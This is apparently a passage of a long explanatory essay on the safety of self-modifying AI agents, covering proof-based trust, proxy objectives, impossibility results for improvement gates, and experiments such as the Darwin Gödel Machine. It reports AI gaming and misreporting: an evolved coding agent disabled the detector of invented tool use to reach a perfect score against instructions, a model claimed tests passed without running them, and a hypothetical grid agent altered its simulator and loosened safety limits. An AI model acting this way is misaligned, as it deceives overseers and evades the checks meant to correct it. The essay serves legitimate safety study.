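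A deadline keeps the agent from postponing the job forever. If the agent has thirty days and no successor after that, the version on day 30 cannot leave the job to a later version and has to press the button. Earlier versions may foresee this and wait, so the agent might act only at the last moment. A penalty for delay works better. If pressing the button loses a tenth of its value each day, the agent can prove that waiting is worse than pressing it now. The paradox therefore depends on a goal with no deadline and no penalty for delay. Designers could write such a goal without noticing, for example by telling an agent to return control to people "eventually".

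### Two partial ways round the obstacle

Designers can let each version trust the next about only certain kinds of claim. Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each can trust the next about claims of the form "for every time t, this holds up to t", provided that a computer could check each case. "Up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world" fits this form, but "Some later version will press the button" doesn't, because it says only that something will happen at some time, and checking any number of earlier days can't refute that. An agent using these systems can justify rewrites indefinitely while preserving a prohibition.

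The method suits goals of avoiding something better than goals of achieving something. Fallenstein and Soares partly overcome this limitation by discounting later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 and at most 1 point per step, all rewards after the first hundred steps are together worth less than 0.0003 points. The agent can then express a comparison between two endless futures as a claim about every finite stretch of them, which has the permitted form. This works only if a computer could in principle calculate the expected rewards.

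Another approach in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, parametric polymorphism, leaves the level of trust as an unspecified number, κ. The child's proofs work for any value of κ, so the parent can read them as proofs at level κ − 1, which it is allowed to trust. Parent and child can use identical code, and the levels do not run out, because no version gives κ a definite value. But the parent still cannot accept the simple principle that its own system is sound, and relies instead on a special arrangement for its successors.

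An online post about open problems in the field, *Vingean Reflection*, argues that parametric polymorphism avoids both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, as does a "consistency waterfall", which modifies the endless chain of systems. The post says that researchers dissatisfied with these solutions have not explained clearly enough what more they want. One concern it identifies is "naturalistic self-trust". An agent should presumably be able to treat its own reasoning as an ordinary part of the world, for instance when it finds an old proof in its notes or a copy of itself on another computer. A solution that covers only approved successors may not extend to these cases. This concern is reasonable, but it is about how general the solutions are and does not show that they fail at the task they were designed for.

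### What a valid proof leaves out

Even if a parent can trust its child's proofs completely, it has proved only that the child's actions will satisfy G. The child may also have its own requirements, such as writing a correct pair of numbers only when its memory is less than half full. It would still pass the parent's test, because every pair it writes is correct. Its own successor might keep this condition and add another. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call these added conditions barnacles, after the shellfish that build up on a ship's hull.

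Barnacles can make an agent useless without making it break a rule. If every generation adds an unrelated condition that holds half the time, the tenth successor will act on only about one occasion in a thousand, so it will never lose $1,000 but will rarely earn $20. Other barnacles could do harm. For example, a successor might insist on both achieving G and copying itself to every computer in the building. If G doesn't mention copying, the proof that the successor achieves G is still valid.

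The parent could demand a proof that its child has exactly the same goal. This would rule out the barnacles, but also useful specialists, such as a child that only looks for pairs of even numbers. The parent would also need to recognize the same goal in a program that represents it differently. Even an exact copy of G would omit whatever the designers forgot to include.

Storing the goal formula G where no rewrite can reach it would not ensure that the agent pursues G, because the formula affects behaviour only through the code that reads it. A rewrite could leave G untouched and install a faster multiplication routine that sometimes gives the wrong answer. If the routine calculates 3 × 5 as 12, the agent could write 3 and 5 as factors of 12 even though G has not changed. Fixing G inside one agent also does not restrict other agents it builds.

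If a stricter rule, such as requiring a proof, applies only to internal changes, the agent can avoid it by building a proxy instead of editing itself, as Omohundro described. Applying the rule to every action would close this gap, but the agent would then need a proof even for routine actions such as ordering a spare part. Treating self-modification like any other action with consequences removes the need to separate the two. The agent then needs a single standard that is cautious enough for choosing successors and practical enough for everything else.

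### Tiling with probabilities

Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues build on this observation to study agents that maximize expected utility. They say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Properties tile when earlier versions of an agent trust later ones. The same definition of trust can describe people who trust an AI system, or a corrigible system that is willing to let people make their own decisions about it.

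An agent with an ordinary decision rule can want to replace that rule. Suppose someone who can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $100, but only if it would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that updates on the result refuses. Before the toss, such an agent would want to rewrite itself as one that pays. An updateless agent doesn't need the rewrite, because it always takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

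Demski and colleagues examine two versions of this rule. One chooses a complete policy in a single calculation. They prove that an agent using this version never strictly prefers to modify itself in a fair environment, meaning one where its results depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. For every policy that includes a self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behavior without it, and fairness makes the two equally good. The result has little bearing on trust, because the agent settles everything in advance and never has to rely on a later decision.

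The other version chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but can lead to poor coordination. Suppose the agent must choose between a red and a green button, then forgets its choice and chooses again. It receives $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it does better to choose red, even though two greens would pay more. Such an agent would have reason to rewrite itself to always press green.

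Their most informative theorem excludes these traps and shows that the agent has no strict preference for any self-modification. It relies on five assumptions:

- A self-modification is worth exactly as much as behaving in the same way without it.
- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to one observation and cannot force further self-modifications.
- The agent's estimate of what its best later choice will achieve is at least as high as if it had already identified that choice.
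- The best response to one observation, considered alone, also belongs to the best pair of responses to two observations.
- The agent knows that its later choices will follow the same rule, but it need not know what they will be.

The last assumption fits Vingean reflection well. The third nearly conflicts with it, and Demski and colleagues compare this third assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The second is also severe, because it excludes the heating controller's April rewrite, which installed a new rule for accepting all later changes. Demski and colleagues expect future theorems to allow much larger modifications, but probably not unlimited ones for agents that learn, because an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change in a finite time.

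Demski and colleagues present these results as mathematical sketches, and their proposals for agents with limited computing power are still conjectures. The theorems also depend on how good the agent's expectations are. They would not protect the agent from a program that proposes a bet only when it detects that the coin has landed the wrong way.

### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say they do not expect the Löbian obstacle to prevent anyone from building AI. People design software, and change their own habits, without first proving that their reasoning is sound. An agent could similarly judge a successor by its record or by tests. Critics conclude that the obstacle arises in an unusual kind of agent that nobody has much reason to build.

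An agent that demands a safety proof for each rewrite may have to reject more than a few good ones, because the obstacle to such proofs isn't limited to obscure or complicated programs. If the agent's argument relies on its successor's proofs, the obstacle can stop it from approving a successor that differs from it only in speed.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes assessments of a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who applied a related method, model polymorphism, in software for checking proofs. Open Philanthropy also published an exchange about the relevance of such work, which attributes to MIRI the belief that obstacles to formal proof will also hinder practical systems that reason robustly, because the two kinds of reasoning are closely analogous. A MIRI researcher replies that the systems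 they have in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than people do. This reply makes the claim easier to accept, but it also weakens the case that a difficulty in logic will reappear in practice.

The procrastination paradox provides the best evidence that the problem extends beyond agents that rely on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which replaced proofs with probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, fell into the paradox in almost the same form. This case shows that giving up proofs does not by itself prevent the paradox. It doesn't show that every probabilistic agent will fall into it, and an agent with a deadline may be safe either way.

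Proofs may also remain useful for checking particular properties of a successor's code. Fallenstein and Soares expect self-improving systems to use some form of logic when they need very high confidence in such a property. The required confidence depends on the number of changes. If an agent will modify itself a billion times and its designers accept a total risk of 1 per cent, the average risk per change must be about 1 in 100 billion. Tests alone could hardly establish a risk that low. For the same total risk, an agent that changes itself ten times under close supervision can tolerate a risk of 1 in 1,000 per change, and its designers may never need to consider Löb's theorem.

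## What if the score only stands in for what people want?

An agent is only as good as the goal in the proofs it demands before every rewrite, or as what its tests measure if it relies on tests instead. Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they usually give the agent a proxy, a measurable score used in place of what people want. For example, the reading on a hall thermometer can be a proxy for how comfortable a house is. A proxy can work well for years and then fail because the agent gets better at raising it. This problem matters more for self-modifying agents than for a fixed program, because these agents modify themselves in order to get better.

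### Why the same omission costs more as the agent improves

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled an agent whose designers value several features of the world but include only some of them in the score. All the features draw on the same limited resources. If the agent settles into a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could raise its score by lowering that feature slightly and using the freed resources to raise a feature that counts, so the state would not be final.

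Their example is a system that chooses what people see online. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the score covers only revenue and engagement. In the model, the squares of the four values can add up to no more than 100, which represents people's limited attention. The table starts from invented values within this limit and shows what happens if the system reduces the two omitted features equally.

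| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | Total value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the score and the total value rise together, so designers who checked early would be pleased with their proxy. After the second row, the score keeps rising but the total value falls. In the last step, the system gives up all the remaining diversity and well-being to raise its score by 1 per cent. A weaker system that got stuck at a score of 10 would have served the designers better.

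The loss in this example is limited because no feature can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss has no limit when, roughly, an omitted feature can fall very far and no attainable amount of the others makes up for it. They also point out that driving a feature to its minimum may do no harm. The model assumes that the features always compete. A system that needed varied content to keep its audience would have a reason to preserve some variety, even if variety weren't part of the score.

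### What counts as a catastrophe

Most known cases of agents exploiting a faulty score have done little damage, and designers could usually correct the score afterwards. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when the damage would be catastrophic. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes but not the actions that led to them. Such an objective lets a designer reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but it leaves the agent free to use methods the designer would have forbidden.

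They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best average result from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or what people want. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a random, untrained network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but does no great harm. The "primordial value" is the average result when a highly capable agent, with full knowledge of its environment, maximizes a score unrelated to people's wishes. If some such scores give better results than others, the definition uses the best. The same robot, now extremely capable, might rearrange the world to produce whatever camera images an arbitrary formula rates highly.

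Marklund and colleagues expect the primordial value to be near zero and the contemporary value to be well above it, on a scale from −1 to 1. They set a safety threshold between the two and call any expected result below it catastrophic. This matches the ordinary meaning of the word only if the threshold is low enough. If the contemporary value were 0.6 and the threshold 0.59, an expected result of 0.58 would count as catastrophic, even though it would leave people only slightly worse off. A catastrophic result also need not be the worst possible, since an agent that deliberately worked against people's wishes would usually score far below the primordial value.

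### The coding agent and the energy grid

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the definition with a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The contemporary value is what the company gets from running the grid as it does now. An agent that made random changes would probably cause a few minor problems at most, because it would struggle to write a change that anyone would accept.

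A far more capable agent is scored on the number of outages and on whether the software passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces the number of shutdowns. It also changes the simulator so that the software keeps passing the tests. The company's figures improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

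Suppose the grid has 40 outages a year, and 36 of them are protective shutdowns that affect a few streets for an hour. Suppose also that looser limits would remove those 36 but raise the yearly chance of a national blackout from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. A meliorizing agent would accept the change, because the score counts the blackout as one outage and the expected number of outages falls from about 40 to about 4.

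The company could weight each outage by the number of people it affects, or keep the simulator out of the agent's reach. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually patch a particular failure once they have found it, but they think there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

They conclude that the risk comes from extraordinary competence, not incompetence. The example supports this only because the agent doesn't control the grid directly. A random program with direct control of the circuit breakers could black out a city. The argument therefore depends on incompetence being safe, which designers would have to check for each system.

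### How much would a safe score have to contain?

The main theorem of Marklund and colleagues sets a minimum on the information a proxy must contain about people's wishes if a fully capable agent is to stay above the safety threshold:

I ≥ (1/p) × D(v ‖ b)

I is the information in bits, and designers cannot build the proxy from a message shorter than this. The threshold is v, and b is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The attainability of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest attainability of any outcome. D measures how far apart v and b are:

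D(v ‖ b) = v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))

A simple case from the paper, with figures added here, shows where the two factors come from. Suppose that 1 outcome in 1,000 is safe and that each outcome has a 1 in a million chance of being attainable. We can model this by giving each outcome one of a million labels at random. The environment then picks one label, and only outcomes with that label are attainable. The agent learns the label and takes the highest-scoring outcome that has it. But the designers had to fix the scores before anybody knew the label. For the agent's choice to be safe half the time, a safe outcome must score highest for about half the labels. With v = 0.5 and b = 0.001, D is about 4 bits, so the designers must supply at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

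Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to need vastly more than half a megabyte. An outcome for the coding agent is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify. A safe proxy would need fallback outcomes for all the cases in which the first-choice outcome proved unattainable, perhaps millions or billions of them.

This estimate depends heavily on how one describes an outcome. D grows slowly as safe outcomes become rarer. If only 1 in a billion were safe, D would rise from 4 bits to 14. For D to reach a terabyte, safe outcomes would have to be as rare as 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. That is conceivable if each outcome is a complete data record, because most such records would be gibberish. But the theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which is not credible for records that differ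 by a single character.

### Do the assumptions fit real systems?

Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and prove a second version of the theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and different groups are independent. The formula is the same, except that p is now the probability of reaching any outcome in a group. They argue that grouping makes little difference, but they show this only for the special case where the environment involves no chance and all outcomes in a group can be reached in exactly the same circumstances.

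A broad group of outcomes is usually easier to reach than any single outcome in it, just as a traveller is more likely to reach London if they can take any train than if they must catch a particular one. Suppose people care mainly that the power stays on and nobody gets hurt, and a capable agent could nearly always achieve this. With p = 0.9, the theorem requires fewer than 5 bits. Writing a safe score for the grid would still be hard, but for reasons other than this theorem.

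The theorem also requires that people's wishes carry no information about which results are attainable. In practice, people form their wishes in the world they live in, and much of what they want resembles what they already have. This probably makes the designers' job easier than it is in the model.

Finally, the theorem is about an agent that fully knows its environment and maximizes a proxy its designers fixed beforehand. Developers today often stop training early, keep the trained model close to an earlier one, and freeze its parameters before release. The resulting system may not go on maximizing the objective it was trained on. Marklund and colleagues claim that their results apply to any objective from a modern development process, but they leave open whether the frozen systems are safe.

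Self-modification could bring a system closer to the theorem's assumptions. An agent that judges rewrites by the proxy has reason to accept those that make it better at maximizing the proxy. In the recommender example, such rewrites would move the system from the second row of the table towards the last.

Limited optimization can be useful even with a poor proxy. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designers supply, there is some proxy and some level of optimization at which the agent does better than the contemporary value. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The agent chooses its policy by multiplying the expected proxy score by a number λ and subtracting a penalty for departing from the best uninformed policies. If λ is close to zero, the agent behaves almost as those policies do, and as λ grows, it comes closer to maximizing the proxy score. The proof requires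 that some of the best uninformed policies are better than others in the true environment. It shows that a good value of λ exists but gives the designers no way to find it. An agent that could change λ and compared the results only by proxy score would never have a reason to lower it.

### A gate that checks for real improvement

Suppose designers do not trust the proxy and add a gate that accepts a rewrite only if it is better by the standard they care about. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Brian Moser and four colleagues represent that standard by a true score J, which may be impossible to compute. Their simplest J gives a program 1 point if it eventually stops with the output 1 when given the input 0, and 0 points otherwise. A program that has run for a year without stopping might stop tomorrow or never, so no general method can work out every program's score.

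The gate is a program that examines the current agent p and a candidate q and always returns a verdict. Let p be a program that stops with the output 0, so J(p) = 0. Let q be a program that runs the gate on p and q, then outputs 0 if the verdict is "accept" and 1 if it is "reject". Although q has to use its own code, a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such a program exists. The gate always stops, so q does too, with J(q) = 0 if the gate accepts it, which is no improvement on p, and J(q) = 1 if the gate rejects it, which is an improvement. The gate is wrong in both cases, so no gate can accept all real improvements and nothing else.

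The argument works for many other true scores, including a success rate or an expected reward. The score only has to depend on what a program does, not how its code is written, and differ between at least two programs.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a single gate, this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem of 1953. Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Once p is fixed, "does better than p" is a property of this kind, so the basic impossibility is very secure. They add an explicit candidate that uses the gate's own verdict to make that verdict wrong, as a model of a proposer that learns to game its evaluator. They also cover search and identify conditions that restore the guarantee.

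*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to whether a safety property will survive an agent's next self-modification. It concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have a lasting certificate of safety. But Rice's theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs, and designers can restrict themselves to programs they can check. A filter that blocks a forbidden command will keep blocking it however the program behind it changes, as long as those changes can't alter the filter. Gumbau Mezquita regards such containment as a sacrifice of generality, but that may be acceptable for an energy grid.

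### Search, chance and secrecy do not remove the limit

A designer might ask a search program only to return one real improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains any, rather than to judge every candidate. Moser and colleagues show that such a program still fails in some cases, even when it can read the code of the program that writes the list. They construct a list whose first item is a program q and whose other items are all copies of p. If the searcher returns q, then q behaves badly. If it returns anything else, or reports that the list contains no improvement, q behaves well and the searcher has missed it.

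Randomizing the gate does not help either. Suppose a gate that tosses coins gives the right verdict on every candidate at least two-thirds of the time. If it tosses ten coins, an ordinary program could run it on all 1,024 possible sequences and follow the majority verdict, which would always be right. The first theorem rules out such a program, because it would be a perfect gate. The same reasoning covers any number of tosses, provided the gate always stops.

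Hiding the gate's code is more useful in practice, because a proposer that cannot see the code cannot easily build the candidate that defeats the gate. That candidate still exists, however, and a proposer can learn to predict the gate's decisions from its past ones. A gate with a memory has the same weakness in each of its possible states. The theorems do not apply to a human reviewer, since a person is not a program that always returns an answer. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on judgements from outside the loop, but it doesn't show that people would judge any better.

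Designers can easily build a gate that never approves a bad change, by rejecting everything, or one that never misses a good change, by accepting everything. Demanding a valid proof of improvement, as Schmidhuber's machine does, is a more useful way to avoid bad changes, but Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements. A computer could in principle list every improvement that has a proof, but no computer can list all the real ones, because confirming that the old program scores 0 may require confirming that it runs forever. This limit would remain even if someone removed the Löbian obstacle.

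### What bounded evaluation restores

The impossible cases disappear if the gate's limits are fixed in advance. Suppose the bounded score counts only what a program does within T steps, and the searcher considers only B proposals, each of which must be ready within a fixed time. The searcher can then try them all. If T and the time limit for writing each proposal are both a million steps and B is 1,000, this takes about 2 billion simulated steps. If any of the 1,000 proposals raises the bounded score, the searcher finds one that does, and it never returns a program that fails to raise the score.

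The self-referring candidate no longer works because it would have to run the whole search inside itself. That takes more than T steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0. The limits can differ from case to case, as long as the searcher can calculate them beforehand.

For an agent that interacts with its surroundings, Moser and colleagues require, in addition to a time limit, a finite number of possible actions and observations, a limit on the agent's computing at each step, and probabilities and rewards that are exact fractions. The last condition matters because a computer cannot always tell whether two numbers are equal if it can only approximate them. Without exact figures, a gate could accept only changes that beat the old program by a clear margin.

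These conditions are realistic, and most automated tests already have timeouts. But the guarantee now applies to the bounded score, so the designers have replaced a gate for what they really wanted with a dependable gate for a proxy.

### How every accepted update can make the agent worse

In Proposition 2, Moser and colleagues show that an agent can go through a series of updates that each raise the bounded score and lower the true score. A gate that is perfect for the bounded score accepts every update.

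Suppose an agent repairs software and is tested on 100 bugs, with a limit of ten minutes each. The designers would happily wait two hours for a repair, so the true score counts every bug the agent would eventually fix. The bounded score counts only those it fixes within ten minutes. At the start, the agent fixes 60 bugs quickly and the other 40 slowly. Each update lets it fix four of the slow ones quickly but leaves it unable to fix six others.

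| Version | Fixed within ten minutes | Fixed later | Never fixed | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| After update 1 | 64 | 30 | 6 | 64 | 94 |
| After update 2 | 68 | 20 | 12 | 68 | 88 |
| After update 3 | 72 | 10 | 18 | 72 | 82 |
| After update 4 | 76 | 0 | 24 | 76 | 76 |

The test report shows four successive improvements, from 60 to 76, but over the same period the agent has lost the ability to fix 24 bugs. The gate scores a bug that takes two hours the same as one the agent can never fix, so it counts the gain from each update and none of the loss. In the paper's more extreme example, the agent starts with ten slow successes on ten tasks, and each of five updates turns one into a fast success and another into a failure. The bounded score rises from 0 to 5 while the true score falls from 10 to 5.

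No candidate in this chain refers to the gate or tries to deceive it. The agent's goal doesn't change, and the gains aren't due to chance, so a stricter statistical test would only confirm that each update raises the bounded score. The updates could even be sensible by a different standard. If customers abandon a repair after ten minutes, they want speed, and the bounded score is the better measure.

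The damage here is limited because both scores count successes. Every quick repair counts towards both, so the true score can never fall below the bounded one, and the chain has to stop when they meet at 76. This limit holds only if a failure means nothing worse than a missing point. Suppose one of the 24 lost abilities was shutting down a chemical plant safely, and losing it takes 1,000 points off the true score. The true score is then far below zero, while the gate's score is still 76.

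Moser and colleagues recommend that designers use the short test routinely and occasionally repeat it with a much longer time limit. A two-hour test after the second update would have shown 88 instead of 100, and the designers could have restored the original if they had kept it. The longer test also has a time limit, so it would miss the loss of an ability that takes three days to show. Nobody yet knows how fast the true score could fall if the source of the updates learned when the long tests take place.

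### When improvement damages the ability to learn

Even when designers notice the decline, retraining can correct it only if the agent can still learn from what they tell it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, describe a "utility-learning tension" between an agent's reasons for accepting a change now and the conditions under which it can learn reliably afterwards. Their agent accepts a change when it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility, as calculated from its limited evidence.

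In one of their examples, the agent learns to sort points on a line into two classes, "yes" and "no", using the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line and gives the agent only one boundary, so it needs degree 2 to learn the pattern yes, no, yes. In general, a polynomial of degree d can reproduce any pattern of answers on d + 1 points. The VC dimension of a family of rules is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way, and statisticians use it to measure the family's capacity.

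Suppose people give the agent ten corrections. If it has reached a polynomial of degree 9, it can match all ten exactly, but it could have done the same if people had answered at random. Matching them therefore gives no assurance that it will get an eleventh case right. Each increase in degree may have raised the agent's utility by improving the fit, but together the increases have made the corrections almost useless as evidence.

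Wang and colleagues prove when an agent that modifies itself keeps the guarantee that enough examples, wherever they come from, will very probably bring it close to the best rule available to it. It keeps this guarantee if and only if there is a finite limit on the capacity, measured by VC dimension, of all the versions it could reach, taken together. Limiting each version separately is not enough. If every version contained a single fixed rule, each would have a VC dimension of zero, yet an agent that could choose among endless versions might find one to fit any set of answers.

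To show that self-modification can destroy the guarantee, Wang and colleagues assume that the agent can always find a change that increases its capacity without worsening the fit, and that its utility directly rewards capacity. The second assumption is strong. An agent rewarded only for fitting ten fixed examples would have no reason to go beyond degree 9, although at that degree it could already memorize them. Losing the guarantee also doesn't mean that learning will fail. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, modern learning systems with enormous capacity often do much better than such worst-case theory predicts.

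Their remedy, called Two-Gate, accepts a change only if it passes two tests. The new version must stay within a family of rules whose capacity the designers have capped in advance to suit the amount of data. Its error rate on separate examples must also be lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely measurement error and τ is the real improvement the designers require. Suppose ε is 0.03 and τ is 0.02, and the measured error falls from 0.30 to 0.22. The old version's true error is at least 0.27 and the new one's is at most 0.25, so the true error has fallen by at least 0.02. If the agent's true error starts at 0.30 and the best possible is 0.10, it can accept at most ten such changes.

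The cap keeps ε small. Apart from a constant factor, ε is the square root of (K + log(1/δ))/n, where K is the cap, n is the number of separate examples and δ is the accepted chance that the measurements are misleading. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a cap of 10 gives about 0.04, while a cap of 1,000 gives about 0.32, which would make most improvements impossible to confirm.

Two-Gate protects against one kind of false improvement. It requires independent examples from a source that does not change, and people's corrections seldom meet that condition. It also measures error by whatever standard the designers choose. If that standard treats a late repair as a failure, then with enough test data and a small enough margin the repair agent could pass through all four updates in the table. The guarantee also does not hold if the agent can rewrite the gates, and Wang and colleagues warn that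 it may face pressure to weaken them. They suggest that designers make the gates unchangeable, enforce them from outside, or require every change to a gate to preserve the cap, but they do not claim to have solved the problem of protecting the gates.

A later position paper by the same researchers, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), applies the idea to human oversight. It calls an agent teachable if it can still learn and generalize from new corrections after any self-modification it is allowed to make. An agent might lose this ability without being hostile to people. If corrections tend to lower its task score, a rewrite that gives them less weight will look like an improvement. If each of five rewrites halved that weight, a correction would have about 3 per cent of its original effect, even though the agent still accepted feedback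 and performed well.

A cap on capacity would not prevent this, because the agent can become harder to teach without becoming more complex. It might even discard the concepts it would need to understand a correction. The 2026 paper therefore also proposes a minimum level of responsiveness to correction, and an agent would have to reject any rewrite that left it below that level.

There is little evidence for the effect so far. Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier on artificial data and compared one version with another that received 2.4 times as much training. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent. When both versions then received the same corrections, accuracy on related cases rose by 0.50 percentage points in the first and 0.44 in the second. The reported spread around each gain was more than 0.3 points, several times the difference between them, and neither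 version had modified itself.

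## Have systems that rewrite themselves shown this gap?

Agents that edit their own programs now exist, and researchers have begun to check whether the changes these agents keep are the ones their designers wanted. In most of these systems, the language model stays fixed and the agent edits its harness, meaning the code and text around the model, such as its instructions, tools and memory. In some experiments a score rose without the intended improvement, and in others a useful change later led to unsafe behaviour. These failures happened on test tasks, and none was catastrophic. It is hard to tell how common they are because some of the studies were designed to find them.

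### Tests in place of proofs

Schmidhuber's original machine needed a proof before it could rewrite itself. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test on programming problems. Their system starts with one coding agent, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The resulting agent then takes the test.

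The system keeps in its archive every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even one that scores below its parent. A meliorizing agent would reject such a change. When the system chooses which agent to modify next, it favours those with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance of being chosen. The agents cannot change the archive or the rule for choosing from it.

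The first agent solved 20 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real software projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent. The improvements included editing part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and making several attempts at a problem and picking the best. Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared the system with two restricted versions. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, and the gains soon tapered off. The other had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, and it made very little progress on SWE-bench.

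They also ran the system on Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages. On the 50 problems used during the run, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent. On the full set it rose from 14.2 to 30.7. About a third of the apparent gain therefore disappeared on the wider test, as one would expect when a system picks the highest of many noisy scores. The rest held up, and the evolved agents also did better with language models and problems that had played no part in their selection:

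| Test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with the original model | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini instead | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, for the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, for the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The last gain is small, but the table is good evidence that the agents became better at programming. It doesn't cover qualities that neither benchmark measures, such as whether the evolved code is secure. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that self-improvement could make such an omission worse over successive generations. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents, which ran with time limits inside a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems.

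### A perfect score with the fault still there

A smaller experiment in the same paper did produce a gap. When its input grew very long, the language model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its results without having used a tool. In one case it reported that software tests had passed when it had run none of them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had the system try to fix this fault. They scored each agent on three SWE-bench tasks, giving up to 1 point if the logs showed no invented tool use and up to 2 if the agent also used real tools throughout.

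Over 150 rounds, one agent reached an average score of 1.67 with a genuine but partial repair. Another reached the perfect score of 2 after only two modifications, but it still had the fault. Its second modification had stopped the detector from registering invented tool use, despite instructions to leave that part of the program alone. A designer who selected only by score would have chosen this agent over the one that had partly repaired the fault.

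The score was a proxy for reliable tool use, and it worked for the agent that scored 1.67 but failed for the agent that scored 2. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had already hidden the detector's code from the agents. They report that agents gamed the score more often when the code was visible, so hiding it helped but did not prevent the problem. The researchers caught this case by reading the changes, which would take much longer in a system that made thousands of them.

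One agent in one run shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. The experiment also used only three tasks, on the assumption that an agent with the fault on one would probably have it on the others. The score therefore took little compute, but it depended heavily on the detector.

### Does a good score predict good descendants?

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that scores well on programming problems will also be good at improving itself, since modifying its own code is a programming task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. For each agent in a completed run, they compared the measure that the system had used to choose agents for modification with the best score among all of that agent's descendants.

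The results are correlations, which are 1 when two quantities rise together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) also chooses by test score.

| Measure used to predict the best descendant | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Test score, as used by SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Test score, as used by the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
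| Pooled results of the agent's line, as used by the Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

An agent's test score accounts for at most about a fifth of the variation, a share found by squaring the correlation. The figures in the table give more weight to agents with more test results. Without that weighting, the pooled measure's lead is smaller on SWE-bench (0.51 against 0.41 and 0.44) and larger on Polyglot.

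The Huxley-Gödel Machine pools the passes and failures of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose each agent attempts 60 tasks. Agent A passes 30, and its two offspring pass 24 and 21. Agent B passes only 24, but its two offspring pass 30 and 33. A system that ranks agents by their own scores would put A above B. But A's line passes 75 of 180 tasks and B's passes 87, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to build on B. In the comparison above, Wang, Piękos and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant, because otherwise the pooled measure would have included part of the result it was meant to predict.

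A system can lose later improvements by building on whichever agent currently performs best. This is a mild, practical version of the asteroid agent's mistake. The only loss is a weaker coding agent, and the system can return to a neglected agent as long as it keeps the archive. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoided some of this loss by using its archive. Its best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents.

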